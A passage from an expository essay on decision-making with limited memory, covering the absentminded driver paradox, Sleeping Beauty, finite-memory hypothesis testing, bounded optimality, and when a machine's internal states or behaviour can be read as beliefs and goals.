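The maximum is at $p = 2/3$, where the plan is worth $4/3$. Tossing a coin in the bar would not help, because it could only choose between a plan worth 0 and a plan worth 1. He has to toss it at each junction, so that he can continue at the first and exit at the second. With a clock he could always exit at the second junction and get 4.

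Piccione and Rubinstein call an agent absentminded if it can face the same situation twice in one run without being able to tell. They prove, following earlier work by Isbell, that randomising can beat every deterministic plan only when the agent is absentminded. If the agent is not absentminded, each action probability enters the value at most once along any path, so the value is linear in that probability and some deterministic choice is at least as good. The driver's $p$ enters twice, which produces the squared term. The tiger machine with a coin is also absentminded, since it can be in *left* several times in a row.

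The puzzle starts when the driver reaches a junction and reconsiders. Suppose he planned to continue with probability $2/3$. On many such trips, he would meet the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so he believes with probability $1/(1+2/3) = 0.6$ that he is at the first. If he now continues with probability $p$ from here on, he expects

$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p),$$

which is greatest at $p = 1/3$. He expects 1.8 from changing his plan and 1.6 from keeping it. But he knew he would come to a junction, so he has learned nothing he did not expect, and his preferences are the same as before. If he followed this reasoning at every junction, he would continue with probability $1/3$ throughout, which is worth only 1.

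Piccione and Rubinstein look for a plan that a driver who reasons this way would not want to change at the junction. The only such plan is to continue with probability $4/9$, which is worth about 1.19. The original plan is worth more and is the best available, but the driver would want to change it at the junction.

### The reply: one junction at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this is inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), responding to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote the central step of the argument, which is that the driver at a junction can determine only what he does there, not what he does at the other junction, although he knows that the same reasoning will apply at both.

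He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed. Suppose he continues there with probability $2/3$, and believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first junction. Exiting now brings an average of $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing now brings an average of 2 if he is at the first junction and 1 if he is at the second, or $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$ overall. The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Any other plan would give him a reason to deviate. For example, he would prefer to exit if he had planned always to continue, and to continue if he had planned always to exit.

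The reply works because this comparison measures the slope of $V$. For a plan $p$, the driver always reaches the first junction, where continuing beats exiting by $4 - 3p$. He reaches the second with probability $p$, where continuing is worse by 3. Adding these gives

$$1 \times (4 - 3p) + p \times (1 - 4) = 4 - 6p,$$

which is the derivative of $V(p)$. At the best plan the slope is zero, so no single change of action can help. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove the general version: the plans that survive this kind of reasoning are the ones that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum of the value.

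A plan can satisfy those conditions without being the best. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, forgetting its first choice, and gets 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and 0 otherwise. Choosing left twice is stable because changing either choice alone reduces the reward to 0, but it earns half as much as choosing right twice. Fox describes the same problem with memory itself, where an agent cannot use information it does not attend to and has no reason to attend to information it will not use.

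Limited memory can make good plans hard to compute. Tewolde and colleagues report that a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time if the agent has perfect recall, but that the problem is NP-hard without it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems without perfect recall, including some in which an AI system has to delete private data or cannot tell a simulated test from the real world. A commercial solver that searches for the true optimum failed on all but tiny problems, while methods that search only for stable plans worked on much larger ones.

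Piccione and Rubinstein are not fully persuaded by the reply. They ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will be in exactly the same situation at the next junction. They agree that he should commit to the plan he made in the bar, but dispute how he could justify it on the road.

### What should the driver believe?

The driver's belief of 0.6 came from counting junctions over many trips. He could instead give each trip the same weight and divide that weight equally among the junctions he meets on the trip. A third of his trips have one junction and two-thirds have two, so the probability that he is at the first junction is $1/3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2/3 = 2/3$.

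Philosophers know this choice from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty is woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking before the second. "Thirders" say that the probability of heads when she wakes is 1/3, which corresponds to counting junctions, and "halvers" say it is 1/2, which corresponds to counting trips.

Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox arises only for thirders. A halver at a junction gives each complete trip the same probability as he did in the bar, so he still values the plan at $4/3$ and sees no better one.

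The result also depends on what the driver thinks he is choosing. Causal decision theory asks what the present action brings about, so it holds his other choices fixed. Evidential decision theory treats the present choice as evidence about what he does in identical situations, so it evaluates a change at both junctions. If his beliefs have to match the plan he is considering, each combination recommends a probability of continuing:

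| How he forms his belief | Changing one junction | Changing both junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting junctions (thirder) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Counting trips (halver) | 0.74 | 0.67 |

A plan of 0.53 is worth 1.28, and a plan of 0.74 is worth 1.32. Combining thirding with causal reasoning, or halving with evidential reasoning, gives the best plan, which is worth 1.33. Tewolde and colleagues study these two combinations and report that the best plan is always stable under both. *Lost memories and useless coins* examines all four combinations and uses their differences to draw lessons about how to formulate causal decision theory.

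The wrong combination can cost money. In an example adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, someone offers Beauty a bet at each waking that wins \$1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses \$1 if it landed tails. A halver who considers each bet separately thinks it favourable and always accepts. But she bets once after heads and twice after tails, so she loses 45 cents on average. A thirder will refuse the bet, as will a halver who realises that accepting now means accepting every time.

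This result makes it hard to say what an optimal agent must believe. Two drivers can disagree about the probability that they are at the first junction, reason differently from it, and still follow the same optimal plan. The calculation of the plan used only $V(p)$, which contains no belief about where the driver is. A machine that carries out the plan has a single internal state and a coin, so it cannot distinguish one junction from the other.

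### Endless evidence and a finite memory

Randomisation can also help an agent that only has to find out what is true. In *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970), Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover studied an agent that receives an endless series of independent observations and must decide which of two hypotheses is correct, using only a fixed number of internal states.

In one version of the tiger problem, the tiger never moves, listening is free, and the agent guesses a side after every growl. An agent that could count growls without limit would eventually be almost certain where the tiger is. The three-state machine only moves one place towards the side of each growl, from *right* to *ready* to *left* or back. If the tiger is on the left, the machine spends about 83% of its time in *left*, 15% in *ready* and 3% in *right*. If it guesses at random in *ready*, it is wrong about 10% of the time,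 however long it listens.

The machine does better if it ignores most of the growls that contradict its current state. If it ignores nine in ten of them, chosen at random, while in *left* or *right*, it spends much less time in *ready* and its error rate falls to 3.8%. If it ignores 99 in 100, the rate is 3.1%. As the ignored share rises further, the rate approaches but never reaches 3.02%, the chance of error after a lead of two growls.

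Hellman and Cover proved that such limits are unavoidable. For this problem, with an accuracy of 85% and $m$ internal states, no machine with unchanging rules can have a long-run error rate below

$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.85/0.15)^{\,m-1}}.$$

This limit is 15% for two states, 3% for three and about 0.1% for five. Their theorem allows the machine to randomise. In general, a machine can get as close as we like to the limit without reaching it.

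With a clock, a machine with four internal states can make its error rate shrink to zero. It stores its current guess and one further bit. It divides time into blocks, testing for left and right in turn, and uses the bit to record whether every growl in the current block has come from the side it is testing for. It changes its guess to that side only if every growl in the block came from there. If the blocks lengthen slowly enough, blocks with every growl from the true side will keep occurring, but blocks with every growl from the wrong side will eventually stop.

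Thomas Icard argues in *Why Be Random?* (2021) that limited memory gives agents a general reason to randomise. In the usual Bayesian account, an agent has no reason to toss a coin except to choose between equally good options. That account holds for an agent with perfect recall, but Icard argues that a randomising device can be provably useful to an agent with finite memory.

### The best program for the hardware

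It seems unfair to call the driver irrational for failing to exit at the second junction, since no plan available to him could make sure of it. Russell and Subramanian's notion of bounded optimality takes account of this. They fix a machine $M$ and a class of environments $E$, and ask which of the programs that $M$ can run has the highest value:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(\ell, M, E)$$

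The standard applies to the program as a whole. It does not require the program to choose every action an ideal reasoner would, or each step of the program's thinking to be worth the resources it uses on its own.

The tiger problem shows how much the hardware matters:

| Hardware | Program | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels | always listen | −20 |
| Three labels and a coin | open with probability 0.21 in *left* or *right* | −9.3 |
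| Three labels and a clock | the three-step cycle | 16.2 |
| Five labels | the counter | 19.4 |

The first and last programs are the best possible on their hardware. The other two may not be, but they show that a coin or a clock allows a better program.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, use a similar idea when they call a system optimal within a constrained class of behaviours. This lets them describe a forgetful system as doing its best. However, calling a system optimal then tells us less about it, because almost any behaviour is optimal within a narrow enough class. An observer who says that a machine is bounded-optimal therefore has to specify what else the machine could have done, and justify that choice of alternatives by something other than the machine's behaviour.

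### Do these cases refute Bayesian updating?

The classical theorem about belief states assumes perfect recall, without which the posterior can depend on the agent's policy.

The tiger machine with a coin illustrates this. If the machine always opens a door when it reaches *left*, the tiger is on the left in 85% of the cases in which the machine is in that state. If it opens a door with probability 0.21, the figure is 94%, because the machine is more likely to remain in *left* when the tiger is there. Although 94% is above the 90% needed to cover the listening fee, the machine should not always open a door in *left*, because that rule would lower the figure to 85% and the machine's value to −73.6.

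This repeats the driver's mistake of keeping a probability after changing the policy that produced it. The probability was correct for the original policy. Neither example is a reason to doubt the theorem about belief states, because that theorem does not cover agents that forget.

An absentminded agent has a further difficulty, because Bayes' rule is usually applied to possibilities that exclude one another and do not depend on what the agent decides. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "being at the second intersection" does depend on the driver's decision, since he can be there only if he continued at the first. It also does not exclude being at the first intersection, because a trip that includes the second includes the first. Thirders and halvers extend the rule to such cases in different ways, and the rule does not determine which extension is right.

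Forgetting causes less trouble without absentmindedness. In the three-step tiger cycle, the machine always knows which step it is on, so each label has an ordinary posterior probability given the designer's rules, which a Bayesian can calculate without taking a side on the Sleeping Beauty problem. But the posterior does not determine what the machine should do, because the machine must also decide what to remember, and the value of remembering something depends on the rules it will follow later. The designer chooses the rules for acting and remembering together, using a probability distribution that covers both the tiger and the machine's memory.

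A defender of Bayesian agents can therefore keep the updating rule and blame the poor performance on the missing memory, but must give up the claim that every agent does best by forming the most accurate belief it can and then choosing the best action given that belief. An agent that forgets has to settle on a good policy before it forms beliefs, because what its memories are evidence for may be undefined until the policy is fixed.

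## When a machine's internal states can be read as beliefs

An observer who can see a machine's internal states and knows its update rule can check whether those states behave like beliefs. For example, the observer might assign each tally of the tiger counter a probability that the tiger is on the left. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) call such an assignment an interpretation map and derive the condition it has to meet.

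### The consistency condition

The observer supplies two things. One is a model of a hidden world, with probabilities $T(s' \mid s)$ for how it changes and $O(o \mid s')$ for what the machine observes. The other is the interpretation map $\psi(s \mid m)$, which gives the probability of hidden state $s$ that internal state $m$ stands for. Leave actions aside for now. As in the update of a belief state, the model and the map give the probability of landing in $s'$ and observing $o$:

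$$P(s',o \mid m) = O(o \mid s')\sum_s T(s' \mid s)\,\psi(s \mid m)$$

With $P(o \mid m)$ for the sum over all $s'$, the interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine can move from $m$ to $m'$ on observing $o$,

$$P(s',o \mid m) = P(o \mid m)\,\psi(s' \mid m').$$

Dividing both sides by $P(o \mid m)$ gives Bayes' rule. The next internal state must represent the posterior obtained by updating the belief that the previous state represented.

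If $P(o \mid m)$ is zero, both sides are zero and the condition holds trivially. Virgo and colleagues call such an observation subjectively impossible. In their example, a machine has three states, which stand for being unsure, being certain of A and being certain of B. In the model, observations reveal a hidden state that never changes. If the machine is in the state that stands for certainty of A and observes B, it may move to any state, even at random, without becoming inconsistent. An observer can therefore sometimes save a reading by declaring that an observation that doesn't fit it is impossible.

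For other machines the condition is very strict. Suppose a finite machine can move from any internal state to any other, whatever it observes. All the states it might move to must stand for the same posterior, so every state stands for the same distribution. This holds whatever the probabilities of the moves, as long as none is zero.

This makes the condition fragile. If the tiger counter has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of jumping to one of its five states at random, it loses less than 0.01 of its value of 19.4, but no reading can give its states different beliefs. Physical memory always has some error rate, so the condition applies only to an idealised description of a machine. Virgo and colleagues expect a similar condition to exist for approximate updating, but they do not give one.

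### One machine, several readings

A machine with one informative interpretation usually has others. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that stores a whole number $k$, adding 1 for one kind of input and subtracting 1 for the other. They read it as weighing two hypotheses, each of which predicts its own kind of input 75% of the time, so $k$ stands for odds of $3^k$ to 1. But the same machine is an unlimited tally of growls, and if the observer assumes an accuracy of 85%, $k$ stands for odds of about $5.7^k$ to 1. Any other accuracy would also give a consistent interpretation.

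The readings can differ in more than the value of a number. Another of their machines keeps two counts, which we can think of as heads and tails, each starting at 1. On one reading, the machine is estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias, and the counts are the parameters of a beta distribution (one of a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1). But the machine's state also determines the difference between its counts, so the simpler machine's reading applies too, and on that reading the coin comes up heads either 75% or 25% of the time.

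After 30 heads and 28 tails, the counts are 31 and 29. On the first reading, the machine gives the next toss a $31/60$, or 52%, chance of heads. On the second, it is 90% certain that the coin favours heads, because heads lead by two, and it gives the next toss a 70% chance of heads. Both readings satisfy the condition exactly. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the machine's dynamics cannot determine which reading is correct, but they leave open whether something outside the machine could, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history.

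### Adding actions

A machine that updates beliefs may still act on them badly, or not act at all. Biehl and Virgo therefore add actions and rewards. The observer supplies a complete POMDP and an interpretation map, and a machine with output rule $\omega$ counts as solving that POMDP if it passes two tests:

1. The map is consistent, where the posterior now takes account of the action $\omega(m)$.
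2. The action is the one that an optimal policy prescribes for the assigned belief, so $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(\cdot \mid m))$.

Their main proposition is that the assigned beliefs then change exactly as the textbook belief state does. To prove it, they take a transition the machine can make and an observation with positive probability under the reading. Dividing the consistency equation by the probabilities of both gives the belief update $\tau$, with the machine's output as the action.

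If the starting state stands for the starting distribution $b_0$, then by induction the current state stands for the correct belief state after any history, and the machine takes the action that a textbook agent would take. Its value is therefore $V^*(b_0)$, the best attainable in that POMDP. The condition on the starting state has to be stated separately because the definition doesn't include it. A tiger counter that starts with a tally of 1 passes both tests, but it will open the right-hand door after a single growl from the left.

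### Sondik's machine

Biehl and Virgo take their worked example from *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. The machine's internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, receives an input of 1 or 2, and computes a new number. If it has just output 2 and received a 2, for example, the new number is

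$$m' = \frac{4+m}{40-5m}.$$

Three similar formulas cover the other cases. Nothing in them mentions a probability, but $m$ turns out to be the probability of hidden state 1 in the following POMDP:

| Output | Chance of moving to state 1, from 1 / from 2 | Chance of input 1, in new state 1 / 2 | Cost in state 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 4 / −4 |
| 2 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0 / −3 |

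Suppose the machine starts at 0.5. It outputs 2, so the next hidden state is 1 with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.45$. It then receives a 2, which has probability 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 is

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.1}{0.45 \times 0.1 + 0.55 \times 0.6} = 0.12,$$

and the machine's formula gives $4.5/37.5$, which is also 0.12. This is just above the switching point, so the machine outputs 2 again. A second input of 2 takes the number to 0.105, and the output changes to 1. The formulas agree with Bayes' rule in every other case too, so the machine passes the first test.

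The machine as printed fails the second test because it is not quite optimal for the printed POMDP. Biehl and Virgo call the figures in the last column rewards, but the machine outputs 2 when it is sure of state 1, which makes sense only if the figures are costs. (Sondik's paper is about minimising discounted costs.) Biehl and Virgo also take the switching point from Sondik instead of deriving it, and it does not fit the numbers they print. With those numbers and a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal switch is at about 0.164, and it lies between 0.16 and 0.2 for every discount factor. With the switch moved to 0.164, the machine passes both tests.

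### Where the model comes from

Neither test depends on the machine's real environment. If someone disconnected Sondik's machine from its environment and fed it coin tosses, $m$ would still be the correct posterior for an environment that no longer supplied the machine's inputs.

The rewards also don't have to exist outside the interpretation, and Biehl and Virgo point out that the actions don't either. An observer can consistently interpret a machine with no outputs as influencing a hidden world, even though it affects nothing in the real one.

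The free energy principle, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also treats internal states as representing distributions over external states, but it derives the model from the machine's actual surroundings. In the version that Virgo and colleagues examine most closely, the machine and its surroundings have a joint distribution over external, sensory and internal states that does not change over time. This stationary distribution supplies the model because it determines how probable each sensory state is given each external state.

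It also supplies the map from internal to external states. For each sensory state, the map takes the average internal state to the average external state. Each internal state then stands for a normal distribution centred on the external state it maps to. The inference is approximate and time is continuous, so neither the consistency condition nor the proposition about POMDPs carries over directly.

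The two approaches treat error differently. The tiger updater that assumes 85% accuracy could be used in the house where the true accuracy is 60%. If we derive the model from the house, a lead of two growls stands for a probability of 0.692, which is correct. The machine then has a true belief, but that belief doesn't explain why it opens doors too soon. If we can choose the model freely, a lead of two can stand for 0.970, and the machine is acting sensibly on a false belief.

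The second description is better because it explains the behaviour and also predicts that the machine would do well in a house with 85% accuracy. The drawback is that the observer has many models to choose from, whereas the free energy principle supplies one. As a compromise, Virgo and colleagues suggest allowing any consistent model but regarding the one closest to the true environment as the best.

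### Optimal machines that fail the test

A machine that solves a POMDP in Biehl and Virgo's sense is optimal for it, given the right starting state. The converse is false.

Suppose the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step and then growls, and the agent hears which door the growl comes from with 85% accuracy, whatever it does. The agent can rest, for a reward of 0, or pace up and down, for a reward of −1. Resting is better wherever the tiger is, so a machine with a single internal state that always rests is optimal.

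That one state would have to stand for one distribution, and the distribution would have to remain the same after every growl. None does. Because the tiger moves, the probability of "left" is between 0.1 and 0.9 just before each growl, whatever it was before. A growl from the left then raises it and a growl from the right lowers it, so the two posteriors differ. (If the tiger never moved, the state could stand for complete certainty that it was on the left, which no growl would shake. This would be consistent, but it is not the posterior of an agent that starts at 0.5.)

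The repaired Sondik machine is less simple than the resting machine, but it has a rival of the same kind. Its $m$ falls below the switching point of 0.164 only after the machine outputs 2 and receives a 2. It then outputs 1 once, and the next input always takes $m$ back above 0.2. The rival has two labels, *high* and *low*. In *high* it outputs 2, then stays there after an input of 1 or moves to *low* after an input of 2. In *low* it outputs 1 and always returns to *high*. If the Sondik machine starts with $m$ at 0.5 and the rival starts in *high*, their outputs always agree when they receive the same inputs.

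The two-label machine is therefore optimal as well, but it fails the first test. An input of 1 leaves it in *high*, so *high* must stand for a probability that this input doesn't change, and the only such probability is 0.663. An input of 2 then moves it to *low*, which must stand for 0.127. If the machine outputs 1 in *low* and receives a 1, the posterior is 0.22, but the machine returns to *high*, which must stand for 0.663. Biehl and Virgo chose this POMDP to show that their definition applies to something, but the definition does not apply to this optimal machine for the same POMDP.

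### Can a smaller POMDP rescue the reading?

A defender could answer that we tested these machines against the wrong POMDP. For the resting machine, we can remove the tiger and use a model with a single hidden state, in which growls come from either side at random and resting is still better than pacing. We can then interpret the machine's one internal state as assigning probability 1 to this hidden state, and the machine passes both tests. Virgo and colleagues note that every machine has a consistent interpretation under a model with nothing to be uncertain about.

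The machine optimally solves the smaller problem, but that is no longer the problem we set it, and the machine now has no belief about the tiger. The smaller model is also wrong about the growls. It treats them as independent, so two in a row would come from the same side half the time, but in fact they do so 70% of the time.

A more general construction handles the two-label machine and any other machine whose updates and outputs are deterministic. The observer invents one hidden state for each internal state and supposes that each observation changes the hidden state exactly as it changes the machine's internal state. In each hidden state, the reward is 1 for the output that the machine gives in the matching internal state and 0 for any other output. Each internal state is read as certainty that the matching hidden state is the actual one. The posterior is then always right and the output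 is always optimal, so the machine's internal states can be read as beliefs.

Every deterministic machine can be read as solving some invented POMDP perfectly, even the three-label machine that is worth −73.6 in the tiger problem. Such a reading therefore does not show how well a machine does in the problem we care about. The beliefs it assigns to the machine are also of little use, because they are never uncertain and concern only a copy of the machine.

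The counter with the one-in-a-million fault must give all its states the same belief, and an optimal policy in Biehl and Virgo's sense assigns one action to each belief. Because the counter sometimes listens and sometimes opens a door, it cannot solve any POMDP under this definition, although it is almost optimal in the tiger problem. The definition therefore excludes a very good machine because of a slight fault, even though it includes every deterministic machine, however bad.

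Biehl and Virgo could fairly reply that they were defining a coherent agent, not a successful one. They present their definition as an example of what an answer could look like, and say they chose exact updating for its simplicity. On those terms the definition succeeds, because it lets someone check whether a machine can be read as having particular beliefs and goals. But it cannot show that optimal agents must have beliefs. That claim is false for a fixed POMDP, and trivially true of deterministic machines if the observer may choose the POMDP.

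### A theorem about regulators

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that holds for every successful agent of a certain kind. To do so, they use a weaker notion of belief, a set of possibilities without probabilities. The result takes its name from a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby.

Both the agent and its environment are deterministic. At each step, the agent's state $x$ determines its action, the environment moves to a new state and sends back a sensor value, and the agent's state changes in response. The observer chooses a good set $G$ of pairs $(x,y)$ of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ has a non-empty subset $R$ that the pair never leaves once inside.

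For example, suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 24 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree a step when the heater is on and falls by one degree when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 degrees or below, "hot" at 23 or above, and "mild" in between. The thermostat turns the heater on after "cold", turns it off after "hot", and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting at 20 degrees with the heater on, the room warms to 23, cools to 20, and repeats the cycle. The pairs of heater setting and temperature on this cycle form a regulating set $R$: *on* with 20, 21 or 22, and *off* with 21, 22 or 23.

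The belief that goes with an internal state is the set of environment states that $R$ pairs with it:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

So *on* stands for "the temperature is 20, 21 or 22". Suppose someone with this belief turns on the heater and reads "mild". The temperature must have risen to 21, 22 or 23, and "mild" rules out 23, leaving 21 and 22. But the thermostat is still in *on*, which also allows 20.

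The definition permits this because the new belief must include every state that the evidence leaves open but may also include others, as if the agent had forgotten something. If extra states were not allowed, the thermostat would fail as the two-label machine did, because *on* can follow from evidence that leaves open both 21 and 22 or from evidence that leaves open only 20.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can give it beliefs that update in this way and always imply that its goal is met. The proof matches the parts of the two descriptions:

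- The pair never leaves $R$ exactly when the beliefs update consistently. If $(x,y)$ is in $R$ and leads to $(x',y')$, then staying in $R$ means that $y'$ is in $\psi(x')$, so the new belief includes every state that the evidence leaves open.
- $R$ lies inside $G$ exactly when, in every internal state, every possibility in the belief is a good one.
- $R$ is non-empty exactly when at least one internal state has a belief that allows something.

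The beliefs are about the environment even if the goal is not. If an animal regulates only its own body temperature, the good set is defined only by the animal's own states, but $R$ still pairs those states with states of its surroundings.

Sets are the natural kind of belief here because $R$ records only which pairs can occur, not how often, and a guarantee of never leaving $G$ doesn't depend on frequencies either. This limits what we can learn from the theorem about POMDPs, where an optimal agent often has no such guarantee. For example, the optimal tiger counter opens the wrong door about 3% of the time. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their results to environments that involve chance.

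### Does the theorem escape triviality?

Virgo and colleagues show that their theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has one internal state, so its only belief is the whole of $R$, and that belief never changes. By the theorem, it has a model of the door and always believes that all is well. Virgo and colleagues do not recommend taking this seriously. The same theorem also covers a detective who eliminates suspects until one is left, and whose beliefs therefore depend on what has happened.

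The theorem covers so much because $\psi$ and $R$ contain the same information. $R$ lists the pairs, and $\psi$ sorts them by internal state. Showing that an agent regulates its environment already involves finding $R$, so describing the agent as having beliefs adds no further fact about it. The beliefs also depend on which $R$ the observer chooses. The thermostat also keeps the room within bounds if it starts at any temperature from 19 to 23 with the heater on, or from 20 to 24 with it off. If the observer chooses this larger set as $R$, then *on* stands for five temperatures instead of three.

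Still, the theorem avoids Conant and Ashby's mistake of concluding that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this advice because a designer can make an excellent doorstop without considering what it represents. The theorem does not show that good performance requires memory of the environment, because it includes no condition for when $\psi$ must differ between internal states.

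## Whether behaviour alone fixes beliefs and goals

An observer who can see a machine's internal states can check whether they update consistently. Suppose instead that the observer cannot see those states but knows the machine's whole policy, including how it would respond to observations it may never receive. McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist in this position, studying a robot that somebody else designed for an unknown purpose. The theorist can predict everything it will do, but the robot's beliefs and goals are still unknown. Several theorems in decision theory can be used to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, and they differ in the data they require.

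### Probabilities from preferences

Leonard Savage gave the classic argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes, such as "10 if the tiger is on the left, nothing if it is on the right". His data are a person's preferences between all such acts. The person must be able to rank any two acts, and the ranking must be transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, changing that shared outcome must not reverse the preference between them. Given these conditions and a few more technical ones, there are a probability distribution $P$ and a utility function $u$ such that the person prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

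$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] > \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

The distribution is unique, provided each outcome has the same utility in every state. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

To find $P$ for the tiger, we could offer a person a choice between receiving 10 if the tiger is on the left and receiving 10 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If the person is indifferent when 85 of the balls are red, their probability of "left" is 0.85. They need not have calculated anything, because "as if" means here that they rank all acts in the order that expected utility would produce.

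A policy provides much less data, because it shows only which of the available options the agent takes. The tiger counter listens at a lead of zero, which doesn't tell us which door it would choose if it could not listen, though Savage's observer would know. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour because they doubt that an observer has direct access to preferences. We can't infer an agent's preferences from its choices without knowing its beliefs, or infer its beliefs without knowing something about what it values.

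### Probabilities from undominated rules

Abraham Wald started from the performance of decision rules instead of an agent's preferences in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). Suppose the tiger never moves, and the agent hears one growl, then guesses which side the tiger is on. Each rule for guessing has two scores: its chance of being correct if the tiger is on the left, and its chance if the tiger is on the right. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one.

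| Rule | Score if the tiger is left | Score if the tiger is right | Prior probabilities of "left" that make it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the growl | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| Always guess left | 1 | 0 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Always guess right | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Contradict the growl | 0.15 | 0.15 | none |

The rule of contradicting the growl is dominated, and no prior makes it optimal. The complete class theorems, which began with Wald, generalise this by showing that, under various conditions, every undominated rule is optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules.

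With two states, we can use a graph to prove that every undominated rule has the highest average score under some prior. We plot each rule as a point, with its score in state L as $x$ and its score in state R as $y$. An agent can achieve any point on the line segment between two rules by choosing between them at random, so the achievable points form a convex region. If a rule is undominated, the region contains nothing above and to the right of its point. We can therefore draw a straight line through that point so that the line does not slope upwards and the whole region lies on or below it. The line's equation is $w_L x + w_R y = \text{constant}$, with neither weight negative. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior under which the rule has the highest average score.

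With infinitely many states, the prior that makes an undominated rule optimal may exist only as a limit. For example, using a noisy reading as the estimate of a boat's position is an undominated rule when the aim is a small squared error. No prior makes that rule exactly optimal, but the optimal estimate gets closer to the reading as the prior's variance grows.

The "as if" claim is weaker here than it was for Savage. Some weights make the rule optimal, but they need not be anyone's beliefs about the tiger. A designer who follows the growl because that rule has the best worst case has used no prior, yet any prior from 0.15 to 0.85 would make the rule optimal. The theorem also assumes that the rewards and the accuracy of the hearing are given. Each weight multiplies a score, so doubling the score and halving the weight does not change which rule is best.

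### Prior odds and stakes

This trade-off between weights and scores means that two agents with different beliefs can have the same policy. Suppose two agents hear the same growls from a tiger that never moves, then guess whether it is on the left or the right. Both score 0 for a wrong guess. Agent A starts with even odds, and scores 4 for correctly guessing "left" and 1 for correctly guessing "right". Agent B starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the tiger is on the left, and scores 1 for either correct guess.

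If $k$ more growls come from the left than from the right, the evidence multiplies the odds of "left" by $(0.85/0.15)^k$. Agent A guesses "left" when this factor, multiplied by its stakes of 4, exceeds 1. Agent B guesses "left" when the same factor, multiplied by its prior odds of 4, exceeds 1, so the two agents always guess alike.

| Lead in growls | A's belief in "left" | B's belief in "left" | Guess of both |
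|---|---|---|---|
| Two for the left | 0.970 | 0.992 | left |
| One for the left | 0.85 | 0.958 | left |
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | left |
| One for the right | 0.15 | 0.414 | right |
| Two for the right | 0.030 | 0.111 | right |

More evidence does not help the observer, because it changes both agents' odds by the same factor. A full ranking of policies would not help either. When the hidden state $s$ is fixed, the value of a policy is $J(\pi) = \sum_s b_0(s)\,J_s(\pi)$, where $J_s(\pi)$ is its value if the state is $s$. We can multiply the prior probability of each state by some positive number $c(s)$, rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and divide all the rewards in that state by $c(s)$. This changes the value of every policy by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

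Savage could derive a unique probability because he assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane questioned this assumption in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), using an example in which the exchange rate between two currencies depends on the state. In a two-state version, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 150 yen in the other, and a person is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first state and receiving a dollar in the second. If dollars have a constant value, the person considers the states equally likely. If yen have a constant value instead, the same indifference is between 100 yen in the first state and 150 yen in the second, so the person must give the first state a probability of 0.6.

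An observer who knew that some reward mattered equally to the agent in both states could settle the question. In the tiger problem, the listening fee is a natural candidate, since it is 1 wherever the tiger is. But the observer could not learn from the agent's choices that the fee matters equally to it in both states.

The exchange also works this neatly only if the hidden state stays fixed. Suppose the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step. After twenty silent steps, B's belief in "left" has fallen from 0.8 to 0.503, but A's stakes are still 4 to 1. If one growl then comes from the right and another silent step follows, both agents think the tiger is on the left with probability 0.22. A still guesses "left", since $4 \times 0.22$ is more than 0.78, but B guesses "right". An observer who knew how the tiger moves could now tell the agents apart. Many more descriptions are available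 if the observer may also choose the environment.

### Attributed environments

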